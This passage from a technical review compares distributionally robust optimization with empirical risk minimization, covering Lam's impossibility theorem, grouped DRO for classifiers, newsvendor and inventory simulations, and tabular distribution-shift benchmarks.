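A user also has to know what the radius on such a plot represents. Sutter and colleagues plot the certificate for their heart-disease classifier against radii from 0.00001 to 10. Their radius allows for sampling error around an already shifted centre, so the radius at which the curve crosses a tolerated loss doesn't measure how much further shift the classifier can withstand.

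The curves can also help with choosing a model. Suppose a second classifier misclassifies 5% of common cases and 10% of rare ones, for an error rate of 5.5% under P. That is higher than the first classifier's error rate, so the second classifier's chi-square curve is also higher at every radius until both reach 100%. But if only the mix of common and rare cases changes, the second classifier is better once more than 13.3% of cases are rare, and its error rate stays within a 7% tolerance until the rare share reaches 40%.

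The curves don't show how likely any of these shares is, and the tolerance is a matter of judgement. But a doctor or manager can form a view on whether rare cases will make up a fifth of next year's total, while a chi-square divergence of 0.0084 is much harder to judge. If the share has stayed between 8% and 12% for ten years, the team might choose the first classifier. A planned change in how patients are referred would be a reason to choose the second.

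## Whether robust training improves decisions, with and without shift

A valid certificate doesn't imply a lower true loss, as Lam points out in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (2021). Whether robust training helps depends on the excess loss, which is the true loss of the chosen decision minus that of the best decision.

### Large samples from an unchanged distribution

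Lam proves that DRO can't improve on ERM in smooth problems when the sample is large and nothing shifts. To see why, suppose the decision θ is a single number and θ* is the best choice under P. A method that adds a small amount t of robustness to ERM chooses approximately

θ̂ ≈ θ* + Y/√n + tK

Here Y is mean-zero normal noise from the sample, and K is a constant that gives the direction and strength of the push away from ERM's choice. The value of t is the square root of the radius for a divergence ball, and the radius itself for an order-1 Wasserstein ball that adds a slope penalty to the average loss.

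The expected loss is flat at its minimum, so the excess loss near θ* is about ½H(θ̂ − θ*)², where H is the curvature. Multiplying out gives

excess loss ≈ ½HY²/n + ½Ht²K² + HtKY/√n

ERM's excess loss is ½HY²/n. Robustness adds ½Ht²K², which is never negative, and HtKY/√n, which is zero on average because Y is as likely to be positive as negative. So DRO's excess loss is higher on average and more variable than ERM's. Anyone who wants a low loss and dislikes uncertainty about it would prefer ERM, a relation economists call second-order stochastic dominance.

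The result holds under these conditions:

- P and the number of parameters stay fixed as n grows.
- The expected loss is smooth around the best decision.
- The chosen decision responds smoothly to the data and to the amount of robustness.
- The amount of robustness goes to zero as n grows, at any speed.
- The robust method's push has some effect on the expected loss, so K and H are not zero.

Suppose delivery times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 hour. A firm quotes a single time to all customers, and its loss is the squared difference between the quote and the actual time. With 10,000 past deliveries, a firm using ERM quotes the sample average. A firm using DRO with the chi-square sampling radius 2.706/n quotes about 42 seconds more, because a higher quote reduces the largest losses, which come from rare long deliveries. The average excess loss is 0.00010 for ERM and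 0.00024 for DRO. Both are tiny compared with the lowest achievable average loss, which is 1, although DRO's excess loss is more than twice ERM's.

In this example, the variance penalty lowers the variance of the loss by about 1.2% and raises its average by only 0.014%. Gotoh, Kim and Lim, whose work Lam discusses, see this trade-off as a reason to add a little robustness. Lam replies that the average matters far more than the variance to a user who applies the decision many times, and that users who dislike variable losses should include that preference in the loss function.

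Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, can achieve a lower expected squared error than ordinary least squares, which seems to contradict the theorem. Lam shows that the gain is of order 1/n², whereas the excess loss is of order 1/n. With 10,000 cases, the gain is therefore roughly one part in 10,000 of the excess loss, much smaller than the random variation in that loss.

Lam does not claim that ERM is always best. Some inventory-control methods outperform it at every sample size, including small ones. When a problem has very many parameters but only a few matter, penalties that favour sparse solutions help, as do the equivalent versions of Wasserstein DRO. The other main exception is non-smooth losses, where Duchi and Namkoong found an advantage for the variance penalty.

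### Where the variance penalty speeds up learning

The argument starts from the earlier bound that, with high probability, the true loss of DRO's decision is at most its certificate plus C₂ρ/n. DRO picks the decision with the lowest certificate, so the true loss is also at most the certificate of θ* plus C₂ρ/n. If θ* has the same loss in every case, its loss has zero variance and its certificate equals its true loss, so the excess loss of DRO's decision is at most C₂ρ/n.

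In nonsmooth problems, ERM's excess loss may fall only at a rate of 1/√n. Lam acknowledges that chi-square DRO can improve the rate to 1/n in some of these problems. For the failure probability C₁e^(−ρ) to vanish, ρ has to grow slowly, for instance like log n.

A choice between two delivery routes shows why robust training can improve decisions and when it makes them worse. One route always takes exactly 2 hours. Delivery times on the other have a standard deviation of 1 hour, and the firm has timed 10,000 deliveries on it. Its true average differs from 2 hours by 0.01 hours (36 seconds), which is one standard error of the measured average.

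| True average of the variable route | ERM picks the slower route | DRO picks the slower route |
|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds above 2 hours | 16% of samples | 0.4% of samples |
| 36 seconds below 2 hours | 16% of samples | 74% of samples |

DRO adds 1.645 standard errors to the variable route's average and nothing to the steady route's, so mistakes are rare when the steady route is better and common when the variable route is better. The variance penalty therefore relies on the best decision also having low variance.

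The two results are compatible. Lam's theorem doesn't cover this choice, because the decision jumps from one route to the other instead of changing smoothly. Lam also keeps P fixed, while the faster rates come from comparing methods on the most difficult P at each sample size, where a difference of one standard error between the routes shrinks as n grows. If the difference stayed at 36 seconds, both methods would almost always pick the faster route once n was large enough.

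### Robust classifiers that match ordinary ones

Under shift, moving away from ERM's choice can reduce loss. If every delivery takes 0.02 hours longer next year, the average excess loss in the quoting example is 0.0005 for ERM and 0.0002 for DRO. If every delivery takes 0.02 hours less, ERM's excess loss is again 0.0005, but DRO's is 0.0011. DRO raises the quote in both cases, which helps only if deliveries become slower.

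In classification, robust training over a divergence ball may choose the same classifier as ordinary training. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove this first for the error rate in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* Over any f-divergence ball, the worst-case error rate rises with the ordinary error rate until the worst-case rate reaches 100%. Both error rates therefore rank classifiers in the same order, even when the radius is fixed at a large value to allow for shift.

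In practice, people train classifiers with a substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss, because the error rate changes in jumps and is hard to minimise. Hu and colleagues show that for common substitutes, DRO still has a solution that predicts the most likely label under P for every input. They assume that P is known and that the classifier can be any function.

To see why this result holds, suppose that 70% of cases with a given input have label A, but a classifier favours B. Its loss is high on 70% of these cases and low on the other 30%. Swapping its scores for A and B reverses these shares. The dual formula for the worst-case loss depends only on how often each size of loss occurs, and it never falls when losses rise. The swap therefore can't increase the worst-case loss at any radius, so minimising that loss gives no reason to favour B.

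With finite data and a restricted class of models, DRO and ERM can differ. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a single-score classifier, any solution of DRO is then a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which puts more emphasis on cases with large losses. For example, a Kullback-Leibler ball weights each case in proportion to e^(ℓ/λ), where λ comes from the dual problem. If the loss is logistic and the radius gives λ = 1, DRO is the same as ERM with the exponential loss. People already use that loss to fit the training distribution, and it is more sensitive to outliers than the logistic loss.

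Despite this result, DRO may still be useful for regression, where the training loss is often the same as the loss that matters in use. In that case, a steeper loss may give the robustness the user wants, though outliers remain a problem.

Hu and colleagues blame the freedom the ball gives the adversary, which can reweight each case separately and so puts more weight on the cases with high losses. Their method lets only the shares of user-defined groups change and keeps the distribution within each group fixed. The groups might be classes, disease subtypes, or data collection sites.

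In the running example, this restriction changes which of the two classifiers DRO selects. With an unrestricted chi-square ball, DRO never selects the second, which makes fewer errors on rare cases but more overall. If only the share of rare cases can change, a radius of 0.111 allows that share to rise to 20%. The worst-case error rates are then 7% for the first classifier and 6% for the second, so DRO selects the second.

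Hu and colleagues tested this grouped DRO on eight datasets with linear models. They did not tune the Kullback-Leibler radius but set it to 0.5, which is large enough for one of two equally common classes to grow to 95% of cases. They chose a separate regularisation setting by five-fold cross-validation. To measure robustness, they reweighted the classes in held-out data to produce the highest error possible within the same radius. The table gives error rates for four of the datasets, averaged over 50 random splits.

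| Dataset | ERM, no shift | DRO, no shift | Grouped DRO, no shift | ERM, worst mix | DRO, worst mix | Grouped DRO, worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Letter | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| MNIST | 10.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 13.8% |
| Satimage | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |

In four further comparisons, the shares of subcategories changed instead of the shares of classes. Ordinary DRO had a higher error rate than ERM without shift in all 12 comparisons, and a higher error rate under the worst mix in nine. Grouped DRO had a lower error rate than ERM under the worst mix in 11 comparisons, but a higher error rate without shift in 11.

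The test favours grouped DRO, because the simulated shift changes the same groups by the same radius as in training. Neither the training nor the test used data from a changed environment. The results still show how much accuracy is lost in exchange for the protection, and that ordinary DRO gains little for the accuracy it loses.

### The right radius and the wrong direction

DRO can return ERM's decision outside classification too, as it did in the toy problem of Li and colleagues, where the loss is |1 − xz| for a decision x between 0 and 1 and z always equals 1 in training. Moving z by a distance r can raise the loss by rx, so the worst expected loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius r is

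(1 − x) + rx = 1 − (1 − r)x

The DRO objective decreases with x when r is below 1 and increases with x when r is above 1, so DRO's choice jumps from ERM's x = 1 to x = 0 as r passes 1. The loss at x = 0 is always 1, so x = 0 does better than ERM only if z moves by more than 1.

DRO makes no partial adjustment here, but robust satisficing does. If the user accepts a training loss of 0.2, robust satisficing gives x = 0.8. Compared with ERM, this lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.2 when z moves to 1.5, but raises it from 0.5 to 0.6 when z moves to 0.5.

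Li and colleagues then simulate a newsvendor with two products. Demand for each is normal with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between them is 0.3. Each unsold unit of either product costs 1. Each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second, and the newsvendor can order at most 105 units in total. An unrestricted Wasserstein ball would leave ERM's orders unchanged, as it does for one product, so they use a ball that contains only normal distributions with the same covariance and a different mean.

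The first set of simulations uses a radius equal to the exact size of the shift and 500 random shift directions for each size. DRO uses no data from the deployment distribution, but it does use the size of the shift, which analysts rarely know. As the shift grows, DRO's losses tend to fall relative to ERM's, though not in every direction. Robust satisficing, with its threshold set from the same information, generally does worse than ERM.

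The set-up is simple enough to calculate the orders directly if the original means are known. For a shift of 16 units, ERM gives orders of 51.3 units of the first product and 51.9 of the second, while DRO gives 47.9 and 57.1. Because total orders are limited to 105 units, DRO has to reduce the order for the first product to order more of the second, for which shortages cost more.

| Change in mean demand | Expected cost, ERM | Expected cost, DRO |
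|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 14.1 |
| Second product rises by 16 | 72.9 | 51.4 |
| First product rises by 16 | 47.0 | 61.5 |
| Both fall by 11.3 | 25.9 | 27.6 |

The shifts in the last three rows are all the same size, and DRO's radius equals that size. DRO saves 21.5 when demand rises for the second product and loses 14.5 when it rises for the first. If demand does not shift, DRO costs about two and a half times as much as ERM.

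Knowing the direction of the shift would help more than using an ambiguity ball. A newsvendor who knew that demand for the second product would rise by 16 could order 39.9 and 65.1 units, for an expected cost of 37.4, compared with 51.4 for DRO.

In a second set of simulations, the analyst knows the direction of the shift but has to guess its size. The true size is 16 units, and the guesses range from a third of that to four times that. Li and colleagues set the DRO radius to the guessed size. This makes no use of the known direction, because the ball extends equally in all directions. The simulations cover 50 directions in which demand rises mainly for the first product and 50 in which it rises mainly for the second.

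When the second product's demand rises, both robust methods can beat ERM even if the guess is far too low, and robust satisficing can then beat DRO. If the guess is too high, DRO beats robust satisficing. When demand rises mainly for the first product, DRO performs about as well as ERM at small radii and does worse as the radius grows. So DRO may protect the wrong product even when its radius is derived from real knowledge of the shift.

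### Stocking ten stores before demand rises

In the lot-sizing study by Li and colleagues, a firm must stock ten stores before it knows demand. Later it can move stock between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Each store holds at most 40 units, and its demand has a mean of 20 and a variance of 50. The shift has a Euclidean length of 4 across the ten stores, so if it is spread evenly, mean demand rises by about 1.3 units at each store.

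Again, the firm knows the direction of the shift but not its size. Li and colleagues guess the size and use the guess to set the DRO radius. They set the threshold for robust satisficing from ERM's loss after a shift of the guessed size. They then evaluate the decisions on 1,000 demands simulated under the true shift, which they don't use to choose the radius.

If the guess is too low, both robust methods generally cost less than ERM. They lead to larger advance stock orders and less spending on transport and emergency orders. If the guess is very low, robust satisficing costs less than DRO.

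If the guess is too high, the result depends on the price of ordering in advance. At 5 per unit, DRO quickly orders so much that later costs almost disappear. Increasing the radius further adds a lot of stock but little protection, and DRO costs substantially more than either ERM or robust satisficing. At 20 per unit, excess stock is expensive, so DRO orders less and can cost less than robust satisficing.

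This is better evidence for a shift radius than the newsvendor simulations, because the firm has good reason to expect demand to rise, and more stock protects against a rise. It also shows that a larger radius isn't always safer. But the demand is simulated, and the firm is right about the direction of the shift by design, so only the size is uncertain.

### Tests on shifts in real data

For tests on real data, Li and colleagues cite *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, a benchmark by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023). It compared 22 methods on tabular data, such as census and traffic records. The methods included DRO, ordinary tree ensembles and techniques for fairness or unbalanced classes. The researchers tried 200 configurations (choices of settings) of each method and trained more than 86,000 in all.

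They take the best configuration of XGBoost, a widely used tree ensemble, and estimate how much of its drop in accuracy comes from changes in the mix of inputs and how much from changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. They also use R² to measure how well the accuracy of all the configurations on the original data predicts their accuracy after the shift. An R² of 1 means that the prediction is perfect, and 0 means that accuracy on the original data doesn't help.

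| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy, points | Share of drop from changed relationship | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
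| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the age shift by resampling, while the other shifts are differences between actual places or years. In 87% of the 169 dataset pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, a changed relationship accounted for over half the drop.

The R² column matters for choosing a radius because cross-validation selects the configuration with the highest accuracy on the original data. When only the mix of inputs changes, that configuration is also likely to do well after the shift. But for traffic accidents, accuracy in California gives almost no information about which configuration to use in Oregon.

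DRO's accuracy varied greatly with its settings, and the ranking of methods changed from shift to shift. Tree ensembles were competitive throughout but still lost a lot of accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found that several older benchmarks left little room for improvement. A model trained on the largest demographic group was already close to the best possible model for the smallest.

If the researcher chooses the radius using labelled data from the deployment distribution, any advantage of DRO over ERM may come from the labels rather than the ambiguity set. A radius of 0 gives ERM, so if the search includes it, DRO can't look worse than ERM on the data used for the search. Liu and colleagues report that even a small labelled sample from the deployment distribution helps a great deal. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* notes that such samples are often unavailable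 during model development.

The revised benchmark, which Li and colleagues cite under its 2026 title, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, covers 45 methods, 172 pairs of distributions and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its tuning affected performance more than the choice of ambiguity set or radius. This is the broadest evidence here against expecting DRO to improve accuracy on tabular data by default. The results are averages across many shifts, so they don't rule out a benefit when an analyst has good reason to expect a particular shift and builds the ambiguity set around it.

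*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compares standard models with robust methods on 15 classification tasks in areas such as finance, education and healthcare. Related work on tabular data found that simple standard models with low error on the original distribution were also among the most robust after a shift.

The move from California to Puerto Rico suggests one reason a general-purpose ball helps so little. The ordinary income classifier was 81.7% accurate in California and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. Its data didn't record how well people spoke English, which affects income differently in the two places. When Liu and colleagues added that variable and used an ordinary tree ensemble with no ambiguity set, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%, and the drop between the two places shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.
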